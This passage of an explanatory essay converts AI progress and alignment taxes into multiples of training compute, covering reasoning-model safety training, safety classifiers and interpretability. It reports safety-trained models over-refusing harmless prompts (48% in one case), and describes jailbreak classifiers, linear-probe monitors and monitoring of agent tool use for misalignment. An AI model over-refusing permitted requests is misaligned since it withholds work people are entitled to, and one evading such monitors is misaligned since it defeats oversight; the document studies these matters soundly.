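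The same scale can be used to check the estimate for reasoning training. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1, at its highest setting, 2.28. With the average k, the difference of 0.51 is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 21. That is more than the factor of 9 on GPQA Diamond but well inside Epoch AI's range. However, k, the return on compute, comes from another company's models. The three LLaMA families gave values from 0.12 to 0.20, and the gain for o1 would be 70 with the lowest and 13 with the highest.

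This is also why Ho and colleagues report such a wide range for annual progress, from 1 to 50 times less compute. Other ways of fitting the line widen the range further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate line at each capability level, through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and estimates a factor of about 60 per year.

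A single capability number hides real differences between models. For example, Claude models do better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark, and worse on a benchmark that involves identifying where a photograph was taken. The index also depends on how people divide tests into benchmarks, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

The formula for θ assumes that k is the same for every model. Better methods then shift the whole line without changing its slope, so a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10²¹ FLOP also cuts it by a factor of 6 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues say they make this assumption because they don't have enough data to test it.

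### The missing trend for post-training

Soon after the 2023 survey, two researchers who signed as Eli and Joel tried to extend it into a forecast. They were working with SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or someone steals them, the developer can't withdraw the model when somebody later finds a better way to use it. A risk assessment made on release day therefore has to allow for enhancements that don't exist yet.

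Eli and Joel called their estimated rates very rough and concluded that the data were insufficient. Many of their inputs were guesses, and the forecast relied on an "average task" that they considered ill-defined. They asked for experiments on how well enhancements combine, and for direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of averages.

SaferAI's forecast remains untested because there is still no good trend to check it against, but SaferAI's complaint about the data has held up well. According to Epoch AI's 2026 review of progress in training methods, developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate a trend reliably. The review's only annual rate for post-training is a factor of 3, from Anthropic, which called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. The index from Ho and colleagues is a better-defined substitute for the average task, but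 it combines improvements from pretraining and post-training.

Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in these estimates. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, reports that no work gives a clean function relating training compute to compute-equivalent gain for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. There are reasons to expect the gain to rise with training compute. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a model that almost never solves a problem has little to learn from. In the mathematical model from *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), reinforcement learning plateaus at first, while rewards are rare, and then improves quickly.

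*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measures both pretraining and reinforcement learning in FLOP, and finds that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining also helps predict how much each further tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute will improve performance. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on the starting model, so a figure measured on one model may be wrong for a larger one.

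Recent evidence suggests that the gains from agent scaffolding are shrinking. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tests scaffolding on machine-learning engineering tasks, using models that can already work as coding agents. Adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a plain coding session helped little and often lowered performance. The proposed explanation is that developers have trained the skills that scaffolding used to supply, such as recovering from a failed step, into the models themselves. The results aren't in units of compute, but a drop in performance corresponds to a gain below 1. In the 2023 survey, the agent LATS had a gain above 10 on a programming test, using models without that training. The tests differ, so the two results don't show how far the gain has fallen, but they are a reason not to apply the old number to a current model.

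### Which compute belongs in the denominator

The 2023 definition leaves the enhancement's own compute out of the denominator, which hardly mattered while post-training used little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training, until reasoning techniques let them use more post-training compute productively.

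Epoch AI illustrates the change with rough costs for GPT-4.5. The new techniques could have reached the same performance while cutting the cost of pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and leaving post-training at $2 million. The gain is 10 if we count only pretraining and 202/22, or about 9.2, if we count both stages.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it began at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months. Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year.

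Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and P FLOP of reasoning training, and that a model without reasoning training would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The gain depends on what we divide by:

| Reasoning training (P) | P as a share of pretraining | Gain, dividing by pretraining | Gain, dividing by all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 10 | 8.3 |
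| 10²⁵ | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 900% | 10 | 1 |

In the last row, the developer could have got the same performance by putting all the compute into pretraining, yet the original definition still gives a gain of 10. (Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning models survives this correction, because it assumes that they used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.)

For a comparison between two ways of training a model, all the compute in the final training run belongs in the denominator. The same goes for the numerator, since the older model will usually have some post-training of its own. Write C for pretraining and P for post-training compute, with a prime for the model that matches without the new method:

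gain = (C′ + P′) / (C + P)

If the matching model in the example also needed 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary post-training, the value in the third row would be 11/2, or 5.5. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* also counts all training stages in one fixed compute budget, and examines how best to divide it among pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Someone who downloads or steals a finished model doesn't have to supply the compute for pretraining, so they need to know how large P is and how much capability it adds. The original definition suits this case if P is reported alongside the gain, because many more people can obtain a gain of 10 that takes 10²³ FLOP than one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP.

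Counting only the final run still leaves out compute that a developer used elsewhere. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute, a gain of about 33 if we ignore the small loss. But DistilBERT couldn't exist without BERT, and if we include BERT's training, the total is 103% of BERT's compute and the gain is slightly below 1. The figure of 33 is fair when the larger model exists anyway and serves other purposes, but it would be misleading as evidence that developers can reach a new level of capability with a thirtieth of the compute.

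Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments before the final training run. GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development likely took more.

### The gain as a function of training compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions produced the gain in language models' compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier estimate put at about 22,000 times. They found that the answer changed with the size of the training run.

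Some estimates since 2023 replace the single multiple with a function of training compute. If the old method uses training compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). If f(C) is 5 at every scale, the new method needs a fifth of the compute, and a single number is enough. If f(C) rises with C, a test on small models understates the gain on large ones.

**Small changes to the architecture.** The team first trained a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They swapped its components one at a time for alternatives, mostly older ones, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss, 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the signals inside the network before each layer's calculation instead of after. The optimiser AdamW had a gain of 1.67 over a simpler one, and a newer way of encoding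 each token's position in the text had a gain of 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made a difference of less than 5%.

These gains didn't multiply. The team built a "retro" Transformer with four components reverted at once. Multiplying their separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. (Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7, still below the prediction.) Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does worse in a modern design than it did alongside the components of its own era, so removing components one by one exaggerates what each contributes. This makes Davidson and colleagues' similar suspicion about post-training enhancements more plausible but doesn't settle it, because the experiment concerns architecture.

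**The move to Transformers.** The second experiment compared Transformers with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The team trained both at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs at each amount of compute:

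- LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- Modern Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so the four changes reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale tested.

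Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, had reported a similar pattern from the experiments behind *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Three improvements that work at any scale had a combined gain of about 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters. Josephson estimated from the literature that the Transformer itself had a gain of 10 to 50 in large training runs. One of the three improvements was FlashAttention, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as saving time and energy without changing the number of operations, so part of the 3.5 may not be a saving in training compute.

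### Extra compute needed and compute saved

When two curves have different slopes, the question of how much better the new method is at a given scale has two answers. At 10¹⁷ FLOP on the fitted curves above, the LSTM's loss is 2.88 above the floor and the Transformer's is 2.26, a ratio of 1.274.

To match the Transformer, an LSTM has to reduce its loss above the floor by a factor of 1.274. On the LSTM's own curve, that takes 1.274^(1/0.067), or about 37, times the compute.

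The Transformer would only match the LSTM if its loss above the floor rose by the same factor of 1.274. On the Transformer's steeper curve, which has an exponent of 0.093, reaching that higher loss takes about 14 times less compute (1.274^(1/0.093)).

In general, if r is the ratio of the old method's loss above the floor to the new method's, at the same compute, and a is each curve's exponent, then

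extra compute needed = r^(1/a_old)

compute saved = r^(1/a_new)

The two are equal only if the exponents are equal. The extra compute is larger whenever the new method performs better and has the steeper curve, because each improvement takes more compute on the old method's flatter curve.

Davidson and colleagues' definition gives the extra compute needed, while f(C), like Hernandez and Brown's measurement, gives the compute saved. For these two architectures, the gap between the two numbers widens with scale:

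| Training compute (FLOP) | Extra compute the LSTM needs | Compute the Transformer saves |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 times | 7 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 times | 14 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 91 times | 26 times |
| 10²⁰ | 540 times | 94 times |
| 10²² | 3,200 times | 340 times |

The lower rows extrapolate the LSTM's curve far beyond the experiments, so they illustrate the calculation and aren't measurements. If the curves are instead extended toward less compute, they cross at about 10¹³ FLOP. Below that point, the LSTM would be the better choice and the Transformer's gain would be less than 1.

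"The Transformer has a compute-equivalent gain of 37" is incomplete without a scale. It's true when a Transformer that used 10¹⁷ FLOP is compared with an LSTM that used 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and either amount could be given as the scale. It is safest to report both amounts of compute and the loss that both models reached. If there is room for only one multiple, it needs a reference scale and the name of the method that used that much compute.

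### How much of measured progress depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues used their curves to reconstruct the progress between 2012 and 2023. They took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
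| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. The two largest sources both depend on scale and together account for 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct.

The factor of 3.7 comes from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation to put most extra compute into larger models with Chinchilla's rule of growing parameters and tokens equally. Here f(C) doesn't follow a power law. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a compute saving from the newer rule of about 2.6-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost nothing at 10¹⁸, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. A developer who compared the two rules at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

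The total also shows how easily the two definitions get mixed. The early Transformer and Chinchilla's rule together contribute a factor of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. On the published curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match such a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the Transformer instead had to match an LSTM trained at that scale, the saving would be only about 230-fold. The published total therefore fits the reading of Davidson and colleagues, although in the same work's formal definition the old method uses C.

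The reconstruction extends curves measured at up to about 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP by four or five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP and made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The estimate in an earlier version of the work was 6,930, twice the revised figure. The finding that Transformers gain more at larger scales is much better supported than any particular total.

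Forethought argues that even 88% may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites two later studies in which that gain grows with compute. The studies differ widely on the size of the gain, with one estimating 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

The experiments held the training text fixed, so they did not measure the gain from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured it by training combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 from scratch. It scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed body of text is a poor way to compare models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text had a gain of 12 and better model designs a gain of 3.7.

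They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. In compute, however, their joint estimate is a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, while multiplying the separate factors of 12 and 3.7 gives 44. Effects that add in points multiply in compute only if each extra point requires multiplying compute by the same factor everywhere on the curve.

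Gains from data may also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suspect that careful text selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps at low compute but stops being worthwhile at high compute. For such a technique, f(C) falls as C grows, so a test on small models overestimates the gain for larger ones.

Another reason Epoch AI thinks scale can't explain everything is that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than methods that need larger runs to be effective would. Epoch AI's review concludes that both probably matter, but that neither fully accounts for the numbers.

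A gain also depends on which old method the new one is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year, with no new inventions after the first model. Compared with an LSTM, their gain grows by about 63% a year, because Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. Over an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2, given the assumed constant factor. A developer who already trains ordinary Transformers would therefore save half the compute by switching to mixture-of-experts, however large the gain over the LSTM becomes.

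## Stating an alignment tax as a multiple of compute

The formulas for capability gains can also price what a safety measure costs, but not every alignment tax fits on a compute scale. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, separated three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022):

- **Performance tax:** the capability that an aligned model loses compared with an unaligned one.
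- **Development tax:** the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, compute and payments for human feedback.
- **Time-to-deployment tax:** the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

Compute is a poor measure of the development tax. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, but the fine-tuning used at most 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, so most of the money probably went to people, human feedback and software. Much of this expense would also stay the same for a model ten times larger, although Leike expected developers to put bigger teams on more expensive models.

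A delay is easier to convert into a multiple of compute. Leike's team took about nine months to align GPT-3, and he later thought three would be enough for a pretty good model. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year. At that rate, rivals' methods improve by a factor of about 1.6 during a three-month delay. Across their range of 1 to 50 a year, the loss could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of 2.7.

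### Paying the tax in inference compute

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra inference compute an aligned model needs to perform as well as the unaligned one. If it needs T% more compute per answer, the tax is T%. In his first example, the aligned model always needs best-of-2, which means writing two answers and keeping the better one. That doubles the compute, so the tax is 100%.

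In Leike's other example, the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. The tax is 30%, because writing four answers in place of one adds three. Leike gets 40% by multiplying 4 by 10%, a method that would make best-of-2 on every task a tax of 200% instead of 100%. His figure is right only if the model writes one answer, the system rejects it, and the model then writes four more. Using n answers in place of one on a fraction f of tasks gives a tax of f(n − 1). This leaves out the compute for choosing the best answer, which can equal the compute for writing the answers if a verifier of the same size reads every candidate.

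Leike preferred this measure to lost benchmark points because it translates more directly into money. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, though a much larger tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research.

### Paying it in training compute

The training version reads the lost points off the baseline curve. If multiplying compute by R adds S points, and the safety measure costs d points, then

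tax multiple = R^(d/S)

The tax multiple uses the same formula as a capability gain, with the loss in place of the improvement. On the line from the comparison of verifiers, 200 times the compute added 20 points, so a 3-point loss gives a tax multiple of 200^(3/20), or about 2.2. If 200 times the compute added only 10 points, the same loss would give about 4.9.

A tax multiple, like a gain, must be reported with the test, the slope of the baseline curve and the reference scale, and also with the level of safety achieved. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target, and suggests expressing that loss as the equivalent amount of training compute. Without a fixed target, a safety measure can have a low tax simply because it does very little. Both of Canale's own studies measure the effort needed to reach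 the target, not the capability lost.

### When the two versions disagree

A developer uses training compute once and inference compute for every answer, but a larger training run usually increases the compute needed per answer too. Under Chinchilla's rule, multiplying training compute by M makes the model √M times larger, so each answer takes √M times as much compute. A tax multiple of 2.2 therefore also raises inference compute by about 48%.

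Suppose the alternative to the larger model is best-of-2 on every task. Let C be the original training compute and I the compute for all the answers the model will ever give. The larger model uses an extra 1.2C + 0.49I, and best-of-2 uses an extra I. The larger model therefore uses less compute if I is more than about 2.4C.

A tax can also be large in one version and small in the other. On the line where 200 times the compute adds 20 points, a drop from 60% to 50% has a tax multiple of about 14. Suppose that the aligned model has an even chance of solving each task on each try, and that wrong answers are easy to detect, as with code that fails its tests. If the model retries 20% of the tasks, all ones it failed, it recovers the 10 points with an inference tax of 20%. But if the model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, retries don't help, and the inference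 tax is infinite.

Either version can overstate how much compute a developer needs, because the multiple measures the value of the lost capability, and repairing the loss may take much less compute. OpenAI's repair for InstructGPT was to mix pretraining text into the fine-tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of remedies for the losses from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. It names model merging, which combines the parameters of several versions of a model and takes almost no compute, as the best of them.

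### Early results

Reports of the performance lost to early RLHF rarely include scores on the same tests for models without RLHF at several scales, so there is usually no baseline curve for converting the losses into a multiple of compute.

Some of the experiments do show whether the tax multiple was above or below 1. As Canale summarises them, RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters on tests without solved examples in the prompt, but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. The multiple therefore fell below 1 somewhere around 10 billion parameters. On one language test, another experiment found a tax that didn't depend on model size.

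### Safety training in reasoning models

Reasoning models have much more to lose. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and fine-tuned them on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two datasets. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it refuses. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same short sentence, "I should not answer this question!" The results for one model, s1.1, on three tests of mathematics and science were:

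| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safety training itself took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so the compute spent on safety was negligible.

Huang and colleagues didn't test models at several training scales, but their results still give a lower bound on DirectRefusal's tax multiple. After DirectRefusal, s1.1 scored lower than it had before its reasoning training, so the tax multiple is larger than the gain from that training. If that gain was 10, Epoch AI's central value for reasoning models, and scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the tax multiple is about 23 for DirectRefusal and 2 for SafeChain. Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100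 would allow values up to about 540 and 4. Even the central values are guesses, since s1.1's reasoning training used only worked examples, without the reinforcement learning used to train o1.

The DirectRefusal data taught the model to stop thinking after one sentence, so part of the drop in its scores may come from a lost habit of reasoning rather than a lost ability. If so, a little more reasoning data might restore the scores for far less than 23 times the pretraining compute. Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

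SafeChain's lower tax also bought less safety. With another of the three models, LIMO, it bought none. The score on GPQA's science questions fell by 8 points, while the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. (The team that created SafeChain had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests.)

Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and warned that reinforcement learning might behave differently. Later work has tried several ways to lower the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists some of them, including safety training with the parameters that matter most for reasoning frozen.

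Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compared several methods on reasoning models of three sizes, which makes a rough conversion possible. Before safety training, the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters averaged 45.9%, 65.5% and 73.4% on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. If all three saw the same amount of pretraining text, their training compute is proportional to their size, and these averages form a baseline curve. Drawing straight lines between the three points, and extending them where necessary, gives these tax multiples:

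| Safety training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (fine-tuning on examples of safe reasoning) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Alpha-Align (reinforcement learning for safety) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| TARS (reinforcement learning for safety) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| PPO (general reinforcement learning, rewarded for safe answers) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| GRPO (the same, with a different algorithm) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
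| SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues' own method) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Most of these taxes are small, and some are within the noise. One of the five tests, AIME, has only 30 questions, and a single question changes the multiple by 5 or 6%. The assumption about pretraining text matters more. If the developers had increased the text in proportion to model size, every multiple would be squared, and STAR-1's multiple at 14 billion parameters would be 2.3. The models may also differ in more than size, since their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 7 points from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and by 19 from 7 to 14 billion.

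The averages also hide large differences between tests. At 14 billion parameters, STAR-1's multiple is 1.1 on MMLU, 1.3 on both AIME and the programming test LiveCodeBench, 3.3 on the mathematics test MATH-500, and 3.7 on HumanEval, another programming test.

The figure for MATH-500 changes again if we read the curve in the other direction. STAR-1 lowered the score from 94.0% to 88.6%, which on the baseline curve is the score of a model with about 4.3 billion parameters. Dividing the model's 14 billion parameters by 4.3 billion gives 3.3, the inverse of the compute-equivalent gain. But a developer who wants to recover the lost points needs a larger model, and doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters added only 1.2 points. At that rate, recovering 5.4 points takes 4.5 doublings, a tax multiple of about 23. The two readings agree only where the curve is a straight line, which is rare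 near a test's maximum score.

Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. They report no comparable models of other sizes on that test, so the drop can't be converted into a definite multiple of compute. The multiple is about 2.8 if ten times the compute would add 3 points at that level, and about 22 if it would add only 1 point.

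### Negative taxes

A tax multiple below 1 means the safety measure raised the score. Canale recommends treating the cost as a signed quantity, because a negative cost has no logarithm. Stating the cost as a multiple avoids this problem, since a multiple such as 0.9 has a negative logarithm.

SAVeR² comes close to a zero or negative tax by design. Sun and colleagues train on safety prompts and reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculate the gradient for safety, g_s, and the gradient for reasoning, g_r, which show how to change the parameters to improve each. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

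g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

This removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, and multiples of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 seem to support that conclusion. But the comparison favors the method, because the model before safety training didn't get the extra training on reasoning problems. The main comparison doesn't include the fairer baseline, a model trained on the same problems without the safety training. If that model would have scored higher than the safety-trained one, there is still a tax.

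The tax also remains on at least one test. At 7 billion parameters, SAVeR² lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 39.8% to 33.7%, a compute multiple of about 1.4.

These scores also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones before safety training, and 48% after SAVeR². Adding harmless examples to the training data lowered this to 22%, but the published safety scores match those of the version trained without them, so the multiple of 1.1 applies to the model that refused 48%. These refusals have no tax multiple because there is no reason to expect more pretraining to undo them.

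### Does a theory of the tax predict how it changes with scale?

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a mathematical definition of the tax. A model represents each piece of text as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that moving this point in one particular direction makes the model safer. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which performance improves fastest. Alignment training can move the point only a limited distance B, because it penalises large departures from the original model.

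The tax rate τ for one capability is the squared cosine of the angle α between the safety direction and the capability direction:

τ = cos² α

For several capabilities together, τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. The most safety a developer can gain without changing any of those capabilities is B√(1 − τ). If the safety direction is at a right angle to that space, τ is 0 and the developer can get all of the possible safety gain without changing them. At 60 degrees, τ is 0.25 and the developer can still get 87% of it.

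This rate measures how entangled safety and capability are, but it can't tell a tax from a bonus. Young describes an angle of zero as the hardest case, where every gain in safety costs capability. The formula for the tradeoff implies the opposite. With ΔS for the gain in safety and ΔC for the change in capability, it is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

At an angle of zero this becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Moving purely in the safety direction lowers a capability only if the angle is above 90 degrees, where the cosine is negative. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so a rate near 1 could mean a large tax or a large bonus.

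Young then splits the rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from overlap in the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what the reader believes. The reducible part, R(d), arises because models represent more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap a little. With m unrelated capabilities in random directions in a model with d dimensions, R(d) is m/d on average. For 100 such capabilities, it is 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% in one with 16,384. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, R(d) doesn't shrink.

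Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against d. If the tax falls as d grows, it would be an engineering problem that larger models solve, but if it levels off, it would be a real tradeoff. The paper leaves this experiment to future work.

A tax multiple depends on the slope of the baseline curve as well as the size of the tax, so even if the split is right, it doesn't determine how the multiple changes with scale. Suppose that a reducible tax falls from 4 points to 2 as models grow, while the gain from ten times the compute falls from 10 points to 3 because scores are close to the test's ceiling. The tax multiple then rises from 2.5 to 4.6. An irreducible tax could have a falling multiple if the baseline curve became steeper.

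The reducible part would also shrink very slowly as models grow. In Young's model, the capability lost is proportional to the cosine of the angle, which is the square root of the tax rate, so halving the loss takes four times as many dimensions. If a model's depth grows along with its width, its parameters grow as d³ and its compute-optimal training compute as d⁶. Halving the loss then takes about 4,100 times the compute.

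The results from Sun and colleagues allow a crude test of the prediction. STAR-1 lowered MATH-500 scores by 1.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.4 at 7 billion and 5.4 at 14 billion. It lowered HumanEval scores by 1.8, 6.1 and 8.5 points. These taxes neither fell nor leveled off, even though STAR-1 improved the average safety score less in the larger models (by 47, 39 and 21 points). With PPO, GRPO and TARS, however, the average loss was largest at 7 billion parameters. This doesn't refute Young, because his theory holds the distance B fixed and these experiments didn't. But every method was tested on the same models and benchmarks, so the trend with scale depends heavily on the safety training method.

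The older RLHF results are also hard to fit into the theory, because the tax turned into a bonus in larger models and a squared cosine can't change sign. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) also reports a switch from an "alignment tax" to an "alignment bonus" above a critical model size, but it uses these terms for whether truthfulness scores fall or rise as reasoning improves with scale. That doesn't measure capability lost to safety training, so it has no tax multiple.

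### The running cost of safety classifiers

Some safety measures leave the model unchanged and add other models to monitor it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers built for Anthropic's model Claude. One screens what the user writes, and the other reads the answer as it is generated and can stop it. In automated tests, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

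On Leike's measure, this is a tax of 23.7%. Ignoring the extra refusals, the tax multiple in training compute is 1, because the model itself is as capable as before. More training wouldn't prevent those refusals, because the classifiers would block the requests however good the model's answers were.

The 23.7% is a share of money, not operations. Sharma and colleagues counted the tokens in 1,000 real exchanges and multiplied them by Anthropic's prices. The average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, so most of the overhead came from reading long inputs. Traffic with short questions and long answers would have a lower overhead, because companies charge more for writing a token than for reading one, and the classifiers almost only read. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so the overhead in FLOP would be roughly the size of a classifier divided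 by the size of the model it guards. Anthropic hasn't published either size.

Newer systems add much less compute. A linear probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that one uses about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The model uses about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds about 0.0007% to its compute.

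*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a low-compute check clears most of the traffic and a stronger classifier runs only on the doubtful cases. If a probe passed 8% of traffic to classifiers that would add 23.7% overhead when run on all of it, the overhead would fall to about 1.9%.

*Exstill* (2026) reports that Google's cascade passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and costs roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. If all exchanges were of similar length, the 8% alone would cost about a twelfth as much. Either the exchanges passed to Flash were much shorter than average or the two figures come from different settings.

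Monitoring agents may take more compute than screening conversations. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its model Astra outside the company for signs of misalignment, and acknowledges that this takes significant compute.

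## The compute cost of models and reasoning that people can inspect

Researchers first report most alignment taxes as lost test points, which somebody later converts into compute. Those who try to make models easier to inspect have often stated the tax in compute themselves. They want people to be able to check why a model gave an answer, for instance whether it was trying to deceive someone. Some decode the model's internal numbers, some train models with simpler internals, and some read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

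### Reconstructing a model's activations

For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. A single number in a list rarely stands for one recognisable concept, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than the list has numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull the concepts apart. It turns the list x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry (or latent) is zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this version:

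z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small. Ideally, each latent then responds to one concept, so people can see which concepts are active.

A team at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. They then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the real activations at one layer. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 0.1.

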